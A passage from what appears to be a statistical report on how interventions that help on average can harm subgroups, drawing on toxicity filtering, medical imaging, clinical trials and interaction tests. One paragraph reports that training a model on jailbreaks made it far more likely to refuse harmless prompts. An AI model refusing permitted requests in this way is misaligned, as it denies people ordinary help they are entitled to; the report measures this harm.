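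The filter also benefited speakers of African American English in one respect. Human raters' average toxicity score for continuations of tweets in that dialect fell from 0.11 to 0.02, compared with 0.10 to 0.04 for White-aligned English. These estimates rest on about 100 samples each, but they suggest that the filtered model was less abusive to these speakers, although it was worse at predicting their dialect.

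Both research teams attribute the damage to biased toxicity classifiers. Classifiers learn to treat African American English as a sign of toxicity because annotators unfamiliar with the dialect may mistake it for abuse. They learn to treat words for minority groups the same way because much real abuse mentions minorities. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of this research, describes evidence that annotators misjudge the dialect. Models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were written by African Americans. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive if they were told its probable dialect.

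These classifiers can also distort the evaluation. After the strictest filtering, 30.2% of the outputs that the toxicity classifier flagged contained the word "gay". Welbl and colleagues found that after strong detoxification, human raters did not consider most of the outputs with the highest toxicity scores toxic. Lowering the score further might therefore remove harmless text about minorities without making the model safer.

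### Subgroups without labels

The studies above could compare groups because the data recorded each image's class or each tweet's dialect. Medical datasets often lack such labels. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detected pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. The researchers measured the model's AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random image with the condition than to a random image without it. The AUC is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for guessing.

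The overall AUC was 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed the model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the usual treatment for pneumothorax. After labelling the drains, the researchers found an AUC of 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated, rather than untreated patients, for whom the condition can be fatal.

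This is a level disparity, because the researchers did not compare the model with an earlier version or with doctors working without it. It would become a harm if a hospital relied on the model and doctors missed cases they would otherwise have caught.

A spurious cue explains the failure in this example, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also identify rarity, inaccurate labels and subtle visual signs as causes. A model for hip fractures detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 91.1% of those in one uncommon location and 90.0% of subtle ones. The last figure comes from just 38 cases.

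The researchers tried three ways to find such groups. Experts can label every important subtype in advance, but may not think of them all. They can also look for patterns in a model's errors, as the radiologist did, but may overlook rare ones. Finally, an algorithm can group similar images. In the pneumothorax data, it separated a low-error group in which 84% of images showed a drain from a high-error group in which 17% did. It found no useful separation in a set of bone and joint X-rays.

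*Beyond Metadata*, a 2026 paper on medical imaging, notes that important failures do not always match the traits developers have recorded. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes finding subgroups automatically and then checking which recorded traits they share. Some differences matched no recorded trait, so an expert would need to examine the images. Even the well-known drain problem can be difficult to study. One of the main datasets used for *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) did not record drains, so the researchers had to train a separate classifier to detect them.

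### What carries over to current language models

Spurious cues much like those found in detoxification research also appear in current training methods. Developers often use a reward model to score a language model's responses during training, and *Rejected Dialects* (2025) examines bias against African American English in reward models. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that reward models are on average 4% less accurate on text in that dialect. Training with a biased reward model could have effects similar to those of a biased toxicity classifier, but the 4% figure doesn't measure how any chatbot changed.

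There is also some evidence that safeguards can help. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared the standard Llama 3.1 8B with an uncensored version on questions in African American English. The uncensored version was about 1% less accurate, and its explanations scored 11% higher on a measure of reading ease. The researchers suggest that safeguards may limit how much the model changes its style in response to dialect. But the comparison covered only questions in that dialect, so the uncensored model may just write more simply whatever the dialect.

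Scarce data is also a problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, and that automated quality and toxicity filters remove it disproportionately. Scarcity makes a group easier to overlook in an average and can make a model less certain about it. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can widen disparities when uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. But a balanced dataset does not guarantee equal effects, since effects on cats and cars in CIFAR-10 differed even though the two classes were equally common.

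A single threshold can also fail some groups in current language models. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) let three small models abstain on multiple-choice questions and chose a threshold meant to keep the error rate on answered questions below 10%. When the mix of question groups changed, the models exceeded this limit in up to 47% of trials. With separate thresholds for groups defined by subject and difficulty, two of the models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials on one set of science questions, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, the models either declined every question or still exceeded the limit in some groups.

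A safety refusal depends on how dangerous a request seems, whereas abstention depends on how confident the model is in its answer. The rule that abstention lowers accuracy in groups that start below 50% therefore does not apply to refusals. A single refusal threshold can still treat two groups unequally if harmless requests from one of them look more dangerous.

Adversarial training on images is only an analogy for safety fine-tuning. It defends against tiny changes to pixels, whereas a jailbreak rewords a request, and a language model does not sort requests into ten fixed classes. The closest parallel is Gupta, Shah and Zhang's experiment, in which training on jailbreaks made a model far more likely to refuse harmless prompts that resembled them. In both cases, training against attacks did the most damage to ordinary inputs that were already hard to classify. The image results are a reason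 to test harmless requests close to the refusal boundary, but we cannot use them to predict how large the losses there will be.

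## When has a treatment that helps on average harmed some patients?

Medicine has better evidence than machine learning on treatments that help most patients but harm an identifiable group. Large clinical trials assign patients at random, so a difference in outcome within a subgroup must come from the treatments or from chance. Three such trials changed how doctors treat COVID-19, heart attacks and lung cancer. A fourth, on aspirin, is famous for a subgroup result that its investigators did not believe.

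### Dexamethasone for COVID-19

In spring 2020, the British RECOVERY trial tested dexamethasone, a steroid that reduces inflammation, in patients hospitalized with COVID-19. Many guidelines then advised against giving steroids to COVID-19 patients. *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19* (Horby, Lim and colleagues, 2020) compared 2,104 patients assigned to dexamethasone with 4,321 assigned to usual care alone. Within 28 days, 22.9% of the dexamethasone group and 25.7% of the usual-care group had died.

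The table breaks this result down by the breathing support patients were receiving when they joined the trial. The rate ratio is the death rate with dexamethasone divided by the rate without it, adjusted for age, so a ratio below 1 means a lower death rate with the drug.

| Breathing support | Patients | Died with dexamethasone | Died with usual care | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
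| Mechanical ventilation | 1,007 | 29.3% | 41.4% | 0.64 (0.51–0.81) |
| Oxygen only | 3,883 | 23.3% | 26.2% | 0.82 (0.72–0.94) |
| No oxygen | 1,535 | 17.8% | 14.0% | 1.19 (0.92–1.55) |
| All patients | 6,425 | 22.9% | 25.7% | 0.83 (0.75–0.93) |

For patients not on oxygen, the interval runs from 8% fewer deaths with dexamethasone to 55% more, so the trial does not rule out that the drug had no effect on them. Horby and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of benefit in this group and that harm was possible.

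The evidence that the effect varied with breathing support is much stronger. The investigators had specified this analysis in advance, as one of six ways of dividing the patients. A test found a trend across the three levels of support that chance alone would produce in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials.

The average also depended on which patients were in the trial. Among the 5,418 not on a ventilator, 21.7% died with dexamethasone and 22.7% without it, a ratio of 0.93 (0.84–1.03). A trial without ventilated patients might therefore have found no clear benefit, even though the drug reduced the death rate by nearly a fifth among patients on oxygen.

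British hospitals adopted dexamethasone on 16 June 2020, the day the investigators announced their preliminary results. The World Health Organization and other authorities then recommended steroids for patients who needed oxygen. The trial gave no reason to expect a benefit for other patients, which was enough to leave them out even without proof of harm.

### Prasugrel after a stroke

Prasugrel and clopidogrel both prevent blood clots by stopping platelets from clumping, but prasugrel does so more strongly. The TRITON-TIMI 38 trial compared them in 13,608 patients who had had a heart attack or unstable angina and were due for a procedure to open their coronary arteries. *Prasugrel versus Clopidogrel in Patients with Acute Coronary Syndromes* (Wiviott, Braunwald and colleagues, 2007) reported that 9.9% of the prasugrel group had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes within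 15 months, compared with 12.1% of the clopidogrel group. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly these events occur in the two groups, was 0.81 (0.73–0.90).

Prasugrel also caused more major bleeding (2.4% against 1.8%). The investigators had planned to weigh the benefit against this risk by counting deaths, heart attacks, strokes and major bleeds together. The share of patients with any of these events was still lower on prasugrel, at 12.2% against 13.9% (hazard ratio 0.87, 0.79–0.95).

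The main preplanned subgroup analyses, including those by sex, age and diabetes, found no significant difference in the drug's effectiveness. After seeing the extra bleeding, the investigators looked for patients who had no net benefit. Of the trial's patients, 518 had previously had a stroke or a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain. In this group, 23.0% of those on prasugrel and 16.0% of those on clopidogrel had a bad outcome on a nearly identical combined measure, a hazard ratio of 1.54 (1.02–2.32). For everyone else, the figures were 11.8% and 13.8%, a ratio of 0.84 (0.76–0.93).

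The harmed patients made up less than 4% of the trial, so a loss of seven percentage points among them reduced the average benefit only from about 2.0 points to 1.7.

The interval for these patients only just excludes no effect, and Wiviott and colleagues described the search as exploratory. A test of whether the drug's effect differed with stroke history gave a p-value of 0.006, but the search makes that weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. If the investigators had tested ten unrelated traits, none of which changed the drug's effect, they would have had about a 6% chance of getting at least one p-value that low.

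The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nevertheless acted on the finding. The 2013 revision of its *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for prasugrel has a boxed warning against giving the drug to anyone who has had a stroke or transient ischaemic attack. In the trial, 6.5% of such patients on prasugrel had a stroke, compared with 1.2% of those on clopidogrel. Among patients without that history, the rates were 0.9% on prasugrel and 1.0% on clopidogrel.

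The FDA was less strict about two groups for whom the trial found no net benefit or harm. It generally advises against prasugrel for patients aged 75 or over but allows exceptions for those with diabetes or an earlier heart attack. For patients under 60 kg, it suggests considering half the usual daily dose, although no trial had tested that dose prospectively.

### Gefitinib and a tumour mutation

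The IPASS trial is the clearest example of a treatment with opposite effects in two groups. In *Gefitinib or Carboplatin–Paclitaxel in Pulmonary Adenocarcinoma*, Mok, Wu and colleagues (2009) compared gefitinib with standard chemotherapy in 1,217 East Asian patients with advanced lung cancer who had never smoked or smoked only lightly. Gefitinib blocks the epidermal growth factor receptor (EGFR), a protein that some tumours need to grow. The main outcome was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies.

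| EGFR mutation in the tumour | Patients | Hazard ratio with gefitinib (95% confidence interval) | Tumour response with gefitinib | Tumour response with chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 261 | 0.48 (0.36–0.64) | 71.2% | 47.3% |
| Absent | 176 | 2.85 (2.05–3.98) | 1.1% | 23.5% |
| All patients, including those not tested | 1,217 | 0.74 (0.65–0.85) | 43.0% | 32.2% |

Gefitinib was better than chemotherapy for patients with the mutation and worse for those without it. This is a qualitative interaction, because neither subgroup's interval includes the value for no effect. The investigators had planned the analysis in advance but classed it as exploratory. They had usable mutation data for only 36% of the patients, though those patients were similar to the whole trial population in age, sex and other recorded traits.

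In patients without the mutation, the cancer progressed faster with gefitinib than with chemotherapy, but the trial did not show that gefitinib shortened their lives. An early analysis found a hazard ratio for death of 1.38 (0.92–2.09) in this group, a range that includes no effect. ecancer's *final results from landmark trial confirm survival benefits of egfr mutations* gives their median survival as 11.2 months with gefitinib and 12.7 with chemotherapy. Many patients switched treatments after their cancer progressed, which could have hidden a difference in survival.

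Investigators had to test patients' tumours to identify the harmed group, because ordinary patient records would not have been enough. Progression-free survival was longer with gefitinib in every subgroup defined by clinical traits, including age, sex and smoking history.

The overall result hinted at the subgroup difference because the progression-free survival curves crossed, with chemotherapy ahead for the first six months and gefitinib afterwards. Median progression-free survival was almost the same, at 5.7 months with gefitinib and 5.8 with chemotherapy, but after a year 24.9% of the gefitinib group and only 6.7% of the chemotherapy group were alive without progression. Mok and colleagues attribute the crossover to patients without the mutation benefiting from chemotherapy early on and patients with it benefiting from gefitinib for longer. The curves did not cross among patients with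 the mutation or among those without it.

The mix of patients also determined which treatment looked better overall. About 60% of the tested tumours had the mutation, compared with 12% and 15% in two earlier trials that had not selected patients by smoking history or ethnic origin. If the response rates in the table held in a population where 12% had the mutation, tumours would respond in about 10% of patients on gefitinib and 26% on chemotherapy. At those rates, gefitinib would have the higher average only if more than about 48% of patients had the mutation.

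Mok and colleagues advised doctors to test for the mutation whenever possible before choosing a first treatment. *Review of EGFR TKIs in Metastatic NSCLC, Including Ongoing Trials* describes IPASS as the trial credited with changing practice.

### Aspirin and star signs

ISIS-2 tested aspirin and streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots, in 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks. *Randomised Trial of Intravenous Streptokinase, Oral Aspirin, Both, or Neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) reported that each drug alone greatly reduced deaths from vascular causes over five weeks.

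According to SHEU's *astrology aspirin and your heart*, the journal's editors or reviewers asked the investigators to look for patients who benefited more than others. The statistician Richard Peto, one of the investigators, objected to such searches on principle. He and his colleagues eventually agreed, but first they divided the patients by star sign and published the result. Among patients born under Gemini or Libra, mortality was 9% higher with aspirin than without it, but the estimate had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, so the increase was not statistically significant.

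Dividing patients into 12 groups can easily produce such a result by chance. Suppose that 12% of patients die without aspirin and 9.6% with it, whatever their star sign. In a trial of this size, each sign would have about 1,430 patients, half of them on aspirin. In about 60% of such trials, at least one sign would show more deaths with aspirin, and in about 20%, at least two signs would.

### Why the medical findings are more credible

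On its own, the RECOVERY result for patients not on oxygen is only slightly stronger evidence of harm than the ISIS-2 result for patients born under Gemini or Libra. Both are statistically insignificant increases in deaths in trials where the treatment worked well overall. Other evidence makes the RECOVERY result more credible.

The interaction test provides part of that evidence by checking whether effects differ between subgroups by more than chance would explain. In IPASS, the gap between the two mutation groups was about eight times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The trend in RECOVERY was also strong, and the investigators had planned to test it.

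An interaction test is misleading when researchers choose the groups after seeing the results. If a drug worked equally well for 12 groups of the same size, comparing the two that happened to do worst with the other ten would typically give a p-value of about 0.03. A low p-value for patients born under Gemini and Libra would therefore be weak evidence of a real difference. The same problem weakens the TRITON-TIMI 38 finding, although a history of stroke is a far more plausible reason than a birth date for a blood-thinning drug to be dangerous.

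The three trials also differ in how well a biological mechanism explains their results. The mechanism in IPASS was known beforehand, since earlier studies had shown that tumours with EGFR mutations respond to drugs that block the receptor. For RECOVERY, Horby and colleagues suggest that the virus does more of the damage early in the illness, while inflammation does more later, when a steroid can help. This explanation fits the finding that dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients who had had symptoms for more than a week but not among those who had fallen ill more recently. But patients on ventilators had usually been ill for longer, so the differences by symptom duration and by ventilation are not independent evidence.

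In TRITON-TIMI 38, prasugrel's stronger prevention of clots explains only part of the harm to patients with a previous stroke or transient ischaemic attack. Earlier studies of stroke patients had found that combining two antiplatelet drugs increased bleeding in the brain compared with using one. As expected, 2.3% of the patients in this group had such a bleed on prasugrel, and none did on clopidogrel. However, the FDA's figures show that strokes caused by clots were also more common on prasugrel, at 4.2% compared with 1.2% on clopidogrel. These account for more than half of the extra strokes, and stronger prevention of clots does not explain them. The numbers are small, at about 17 strokes on prasugrel and three on clopidogrel, so some of the difference may be chance.

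Replication has mostly confirmed the benefits rather than the harms. *Advances in molecular-based personalized non-small-cell lung cancer therapy* describes two other trials of gefitinib, which enrolled only patients with EGFR mutations and so could not show what happens to patients without them. Median progression-free survival was 10.8 months with gefitinib and 5.4 with chemotherapy in one trial, and 9.2 and 6.3 months in the other. The best support for the finding in patients without the mutation comes from an earlier trial cited by Mok and colleagues, in which gefitinib shrank tumours in only 2.6% of 116 such patients, compared with 37.5% of 16 patients with the mutation.

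The evidence for dexamethasone has a similar gap. An analysis of seven steroid trials, including RECOVERY, confirmed the benefit for critically ill patients but did not cover patients who needed no oxygen. *Higher dose corticosteroids in hospitalised COVID-19 patients requiring ventilatory support (RECOVERY)* mentions a later finding that higher doses harmed patients who had low oxygen levels but were not on ventilatory support. This finding makes harm in milder cases more plausible, but it is not direct evidence about the original dose in patients who need no oxygen. Such gaps are hard to fill because doctors are reluctant to assign patients to a treatment they believe will harm them.

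### What an average result can support

A large average benefit can hide harm to some patients. IPASS had a larger proportional benefit on its main outcome than RECOVERY or TRITON-TIMI 38. Yet in IPASS, gefitinib was clearly worse than chemotherapy for 40% of the patients whose tumours the investigators could test.

ISIS-2 shows why doctors should not simply replace the average result with the result for each patient's subgroup. The average came from more than 17,000 patients, and there was no reason to think that star signs affect how aspirin works. The average was therefore a better guide to treating a patient born under Libra than the figure for Gemini and Libra, and a doctor who followed the subgroup figure would have withheld a drug that saves lives.

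## How is an interaction between a trait and a treatment tested?

Researchers can test an interaction with ordinary regression, but they usually need far more data than they would to test an average effect. During decades of trying to match treatments to people, many psychologists underestimated how much data they needed.

### The search for aptitude-treatment interactions

The educational psychologist Lee Cronbach called for this research in a presidential address to the American Psychological Association, *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (Cronbach, 1957). He argued that psychologists had split into two camps. Experimenters looked for the treatment with the best average result and dismissed differences between people as error. Correlational psychologists studied those differences but took the treatment as given. Cronbach wanted the two camps to work together to find out which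 treatment suits whom.

Cronbach gave the example of a study in Vienna in which some children watched a film and others read its soundtrack as a text. Average comprehension was almost the same in both groups. But scores on a general mental test correlated 0.77 with comprehension of the film and only 0.30 with comprehension of the text. If comprehension varied about equally in both groups, the film was better for children with high test scores and the text for those with low ones.

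Cronbach and Richard Snow reviewed two decades of such studies in their 1977 handbook, *Aptitudes and Instructional Methods*. They defined an aptitude as any characteristic that predicts how well a person will do under a given treatment. Snow reported their conclusion in *Research on Aptitudes* (1976): aptitude-treatment interactions clearly existed, but few were well understood and none were ready for use in teaching. In one experiment, anxious college students learned more when the teacher did most of the talking, and calmer students learned more when they took part. A second experiment found the same pattern, but a third made it harder to explain.

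By 1975 Cronbach doubted the whole approach. *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (von Hippel and Schuetze, 2025) describes an address he gave that year, in which he reported that similar studies kept finding different interactions. Each interaction may have depended on further traits, which would make the search almost endless. Cronbach called this a "hall of mirrors that extends to infinity". With ten traits, a treatment's effect could depend on any single trait, any of 45 pairs or any of 120 sets of three.

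Von Hippel and Schuetze conclude that seven decades of searching for interactions have given disappointing results. In four large projects that repeated published social science studies, about one in five interactions replicated, compared with half of main effects (the average effects of a treatment). They mostly blame small samples, weak theories and too many tests, and don't infer that real interactions are absent.

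### Regression with a product term

The standard test uses a regression that includes the product of the treatment and the trait. Let $T$ be 1 with the treatment and 0 without it, and let $X$ be the trait:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 X + \beta_3 TX + \varepsilon$$

The invented test set of 1,000 prompts from the start of this report illustrates each coefficient. The intervention raised the share of safe responses from 80% to 90% in English and lowered it from 90% to 60% in a second language. Here $X$ is 0 for English and 1 for the second language.

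| Coefficient | Meaning | Value in points |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta_0$ | Average outcome without the treatment when $X = 0$ | 80 |
| $\beta_1$ | Effect of the treatment when $X = 0$ | +10 |
| $\beta_2$ | Difference in outcome per unit of $X$ without the treatment | +10 |
| $\beta_3$ | Change in the treatment's effect per unit of $X$ | −40 |

The conditional average treatment effect is $\beta_1 + \beta_3 x$, which is 10 points for English and −30 points for the second language. The interaction is tested by checking whether $\beta_3$ differs from zero. $\beta_2$ measures only the difference in outcome level between the two language groups.

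$\beta_1$ is the effect in English only, though readers often mistake it for the average effect. If the analyst first subtracts the mean of $X$ (0.1 here) from $X$, $\beta_1$ becomes 6, the average effect over all 1,000 prompts. This step, called centring, leaves $\beta_3$ at −40. Von Hippel and Schuetze show that centring doesn't change the precision of the interaction estimate either, although some textbooks recommend it for improving precision.

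When the outcome is yes or no, analysts often use logistic regression, which measures effects in log-odds. On that scale, a rise from 50% to 60% is an effect of 0.41 and a rise from 80% to 90% is 0.81, although both are ten percentage points. A product term can therefore be significant just because two subgroups started at different levels. Von Hippel and Schuetze advise checking an interaction on both the log-odds and probability scales.

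### Where the effect turns negative

An analyst can plot the outcome against the trait, with one line for treatment and one for no treatment. The gap between the lines is the effect. Psychologists call an interaction ordinal if the gap changes size but the lines do not cross within the range of the trait, and disordinal if they do cross. A disordinal interaction here is qualitative, because the effect changes sign where the lines cross. The distinction is essential in a search for harm, although Snow considered it unimportant for theories of learning.

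The lines cross at $x = -\beta_1/\beta_3$, which may lie outside the range the researchers studied. Smith and Sechrest (1991), in *Treatment of Aptitude × Treatment Interactions*, imagine two therapies that work equally well when the therapist has two years of experience, but one works better when the therapist has four. If the trend also holds below two years, the other therapy is better for beginners. Researchers cannot tell from two points whether the trend is a straight line, so Smith and Sechrest recommend at least three.

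Even within the range, the crossing point is only an estimate. In 1936, Palmer Johnson and Jerzy Neyman published a method for finding the values of a trait at which the evidence of benefit or harm is statistically significant. If $b_1$ and $b_3$ are the estimates of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_3$, the effect at $x$ is $b_1 + b_3x$, with a standard error of

$$SE(x) = \sqrt{\text{Var}(b_1) + 2x\,\text{Cov}(b_1, b_3) + x^2\,\text{Var}(b_3)}$$

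The boundaries are the values of $x$ at which the effect is 1.96 standard errors from zero. Writing this condition as an equation and squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $x$.

Suppose a steering vector makes a model refuse less. Each test request has a danger rating $x$ from 0 to 10, with a mean of 4, and the estimated effect on the share of acceptable responses is $12 - 2x$ percentage points. The average effect is a gain of 4 points, and the effect reaches zero at a rating of 6. If the standard error is 1 point for the effect at the mean rating and 0.4 for the slope, the gain is significant below a rating of about 5.0 and the loss is significant above about 7.8. Between those ratings, it is unclear whether steering helps or harms.

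The figure of 1.96 is correct for a single rating chosen in advance. To cover every rating at once, the analyst can use 2.45, which moves the start of the harmed range to about 8.5. Both calculations assume that the effect changes linearly with the rating. If the loss began abruptly at a rating of 9, either calculation could put the boundary in the wrong place.

### The Gail-Simon test

When the trait is a set of categories, such as languages, a significant interaction shows only that the effects differ. They could all be positive. In 1985, Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published a test for effects in opposite directions. Let $D_k$ be the estimated effect in stratum $k$, with positive values meaning benefit, and let $s_k$ be its standard error. The test uses two sums:

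$$Q_{\text{benefit}} = \sum_{D_k > 0} \frac{D_k^2}{s_k^2}, \qquad Q_{\text{harm}} = \sum_{D_k < 0} \frac{D_k^2}{s_k^2}$$

The result is significant only if the smaller sum exceeds a threshold, so the data must contain strong evidence of both benefit and harm. At the 5% level, the threshold is 2.71 for two strata, 4.23 for three and 10.99 for ten.

The table applies the test to the three medical trials with credible subgroup findings, using logarithms of their published ratios and confidence intervals.

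| Trial | Strata | Evidence of benefit | Evidence of harm | Threshold | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPASS (gefitinib) | 2 | 25.0 | 38.3 | 2.71 | < 0.001 |
| TRITON-TIMI 38 (prasugrel) | 2 | 11.5 | 4.2 | 2.71 | 0.02 |
| RECOVERY (dexamethasone) | 3 | 22.8 | 1.7 | 4.23 | 0.20 |

In RECOVERY, dexamethasone's effect almost certainly varied with breathing support, but the Gail-Simon test gives much weaker evidence that the effect reversed direction. The p-value for prasugrel is not adjusted for the investigators' search through several traits.

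The test can easily miss harm in one small stratum. If only one of ten strata shows a loss, that loss must be at least 3.3 standard errors for the result to be significant. A non-significant result is therefore poor evidence that an intervention is safe for everyone.

### Why interactions need so much data

Suppose a trial has $N$ people, half of them treated, and two strata of equal size. The outcome has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ within each group. The average effect is the difference between two means, each from $N/2$ people, so its standard error is

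$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The interaction is the difference between the two strata's effects. It involves four means, each from $N/4$ people:

$$\sqrt{4 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so estimating an interaction as large as the average effect with the same relative precision takes four times as many people. An interaction half as large takes 16 times as many. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives this derivation in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). The first three rows below use Gelman's examples, and the fourth adds a harmed stratum.

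| Effect in stratum A | Effect in stratum B | Average effect | Difference | Sample needed, relative to the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | The same |
| 50 | −10 | 20 | 60 | 0.44 times |

Effects in opposite directions, as in the last row, always differ by more than twice their average, so with equal strata the difference is easier to detect than the average effect. But a difference between strata does not prove harm. To show that the effect in stratum B is below zero, researchers must detect a 10-point loss using half the sample, which requires a total sample eight times as large as the one needed to detect the 20-point average effect.

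Harmed strata are often small. If one stratum makes up a share $p$ of the sample, the standard error of the interaction is $2\sigma/\sqrt{Np(1-p)}$. With a 10% stratum, the trial needs about 2.8 times as many people as with equal strata for the same precision. Researchers who choose their own sample can reduce this number by including more people from the small stratum.

Most studies have only enough data to detect the average effect. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting its average effect has about a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. When it detects one, the estimate is on average more than three times the true size, because only an exaggerated estimate can reach significance.

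Such calculations help explain why the search for aptitude-treatment interactions went badly. According to Smith and Sechrest, Cronbach and Snow suggested about 100 people per treatment, more than almost any study of psychotherapy had. With two treatments and two equal strata, a sample of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference in treatment effect between the strata of about 0.8 standard deviations. Von Hippel and Schuetze put the median published interaction in psychology at 0.05 standard deviations, and detecting a difference that small would take about 50,000 people in total.

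Running the same prompts with and without an intervention can reduce standard errors, because differences between prompts cancel out. But the interaction's standard error is still twice that of the average effect when the two strata are equal.

### Comparing significance and testing many groups

Researchers sometimes mistakenly claim an interaction because an effect is significant in one group and not in another. In Fukui's simulations with GPT-4o-mini, for example, the safety instruction had a significant effect in English but not in Japanese. The difference between these effects is only about 1.1 times its standard error, so chance could easily explain it.

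An effect can even be significant in both groups and look twice as large in one without good evidence of a difference. Von Hippel and Schuetze reanalysed Project STAR, an experiment that randomly assigned pupils in 79 Tennessee schools to small or regular classes. Small classes raised kindergarten reading scores by 0.31 standard deviations among Black pupils and 0.15 among white pupils. The standard errors were 0.10 and 0.05, so a direct comparison gives

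$$z = \frac{0.31 - 0.15}{\sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.05^2}} \approx 1.4$$

This is below the usual threshold of 1.96, and a regression with a product term gave a p-value of 0.12. Many researchers had nevertheless reported that small classes helped Black pupils more.

Researchers who test many groups are also more likely to find false interactions. If none of $k$ independent interactions is real, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is $1 - 0.95^k$, or 40% for 10 tests and 64% for 20. Anthropic's evaluation of its system prompt covered 112 combinations of policy area and language. If the prompt had the same effect in all of them, separate tests at the 0.05 level would still produce five or six false interactions on average.

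The usual remedy is to adjust the p-values. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each one by the number of tests. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less than that, and so on. It gives the same protection against even one false finding but misses fewer real ones. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is more lenient and limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results.

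Von Hippel and Schuetze demonstrate these corrections on 92 Texas teacher-training programmes. Before correction, seven appeared to differ significantly from the average in their effect on pupils' reading scores, although four or five would be expected to by chance. The smallest p-value rose from 0.0006 to 0.055 under all three corrections. The next rose from 0.0045 to 0.41 with Holm and 0.21 with Benjamini-Hochberg. An overall test still indicated that the programmes differed somewhat ($p = 0.02$), but the data were insufficient to identify which ones were better or worse.

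Correcting for multiple tests also makes real harm harder to detect. With 112 tests and a Bonferroni correction, an estimate must be about 3.5 standard errors from zero to count as significant. Keeping an 80% chance of detecting a given loss would take about 2.4 times as much data in each stratum as a single test would need.

Low power makes a significant result less trustworthy even when researchers test few interactions. Von Hippel and Schuetze cite an estimate that a typical psychology study has an 18% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.2 standard deviations. At that power, about 22% of significant findings will be false if researchers test one false interaction for every real one, and 58% will be false if they test five for every real one.

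### Effects that vary across test questions

Psychologists usually look for traits of people that change a treatment's effect, but the effect can also depend on the test question. A course on fractions may raise scores only on questions about fractions, and training in test-taking may help only with multiple-choice questions. In *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Item-Level Outcome Data*, Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues (2024) used models that allow for this to analyse 20 randomised trials in education, economics and health, and found variation that the average effects had hidden.

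For a pupil $j$ and a question $i$, such a model has the form

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y_{ij} = 1) = \theta_j + b_i + (\beta + \zeta_i)\,T_j$$

where $\theta_j$ is the pupil's ability without the treatment, $b_i$ is how easy the question is and $\beta$ is the average effect in log-odds. The term $\zeta_i$ is the amount by which the effect on question $i$ differs from the average. The model usually assumes that these differences follow a normal distribution, and it estimates their standard deviation, $\sigma_\zeta$.

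This form is the closest to a benchmark of prompts, with prompts in place of questions and models, or repeated runs of one model, in place of pupils. If an intervention has an average effect of 0.5 and $\sigma_\zeta$ is also 0.5, it makes an acceptable response less likely on about 16% of prompts. If the model responds acceptably to a new prompt 80% of the time without the intervention, the rate with the intervention would probably be between 71% and 95%.

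Ignoring this variation between prompts makes an average look more certain than it is. In the example, when a benchmark of 50 prompts is used to estimate the average over similar prompts, the standard error is at least 0.07, even if the developer runs each prompt thousands of times. Only adding prompts can lower that minimum. The same applies within a stratum, so 20 prompts in one language remain a small sample however often the developer repeats them.

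Item-level models can also correct a misleading interaction. If a course helps mainly with easy questions, weaker pupils may appear to benefit more because stronger pupils already answer those questions correctly. Gilbert and colleagues address this by letting the treatment's effect on each question correlate with the question's difficulty. The same correction could matter when a developer compares an intervention's effects on a weak AI model and a strong one.

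To look for a harmed subgroup, a developer can let the effect depend on a trait of the prompt, with $\zeta_i = \gamma X_i + u_i$. $X_i$ is a trait such as language, $\gamma$ is its interaction with the intervention, and $u_i$ is the variation that the trait does not explain. If $u_i$ varies widely, the intervention may harm prompts that the trait does not identify. Assuming a normal distribution can hide such harm if the prompts form separate clusters, as Tan and colleagues found in some of their steering datasets. A developer who does not know which traits distinguish the clusters would need to search many traits at once, for instance with a causal forest.

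## How does a causal forest look for harmed subgroups?

A causal forest is an ensemble of decision trees that estimates how a treatment's effect varies with many traits at once. It can find, for example, that a safety intervention does harm only on long medical questions in Portuguese, even if nobody thought to test that combination. In a regression with a product term, the analyst must decide in advance which traits might matter and how they combine. Athey, Tibshirani and Wager (2016) describe the current form of the method in *Generalized Random Forests* and released it as a free software package called grf.

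### Removing what the traits already predict

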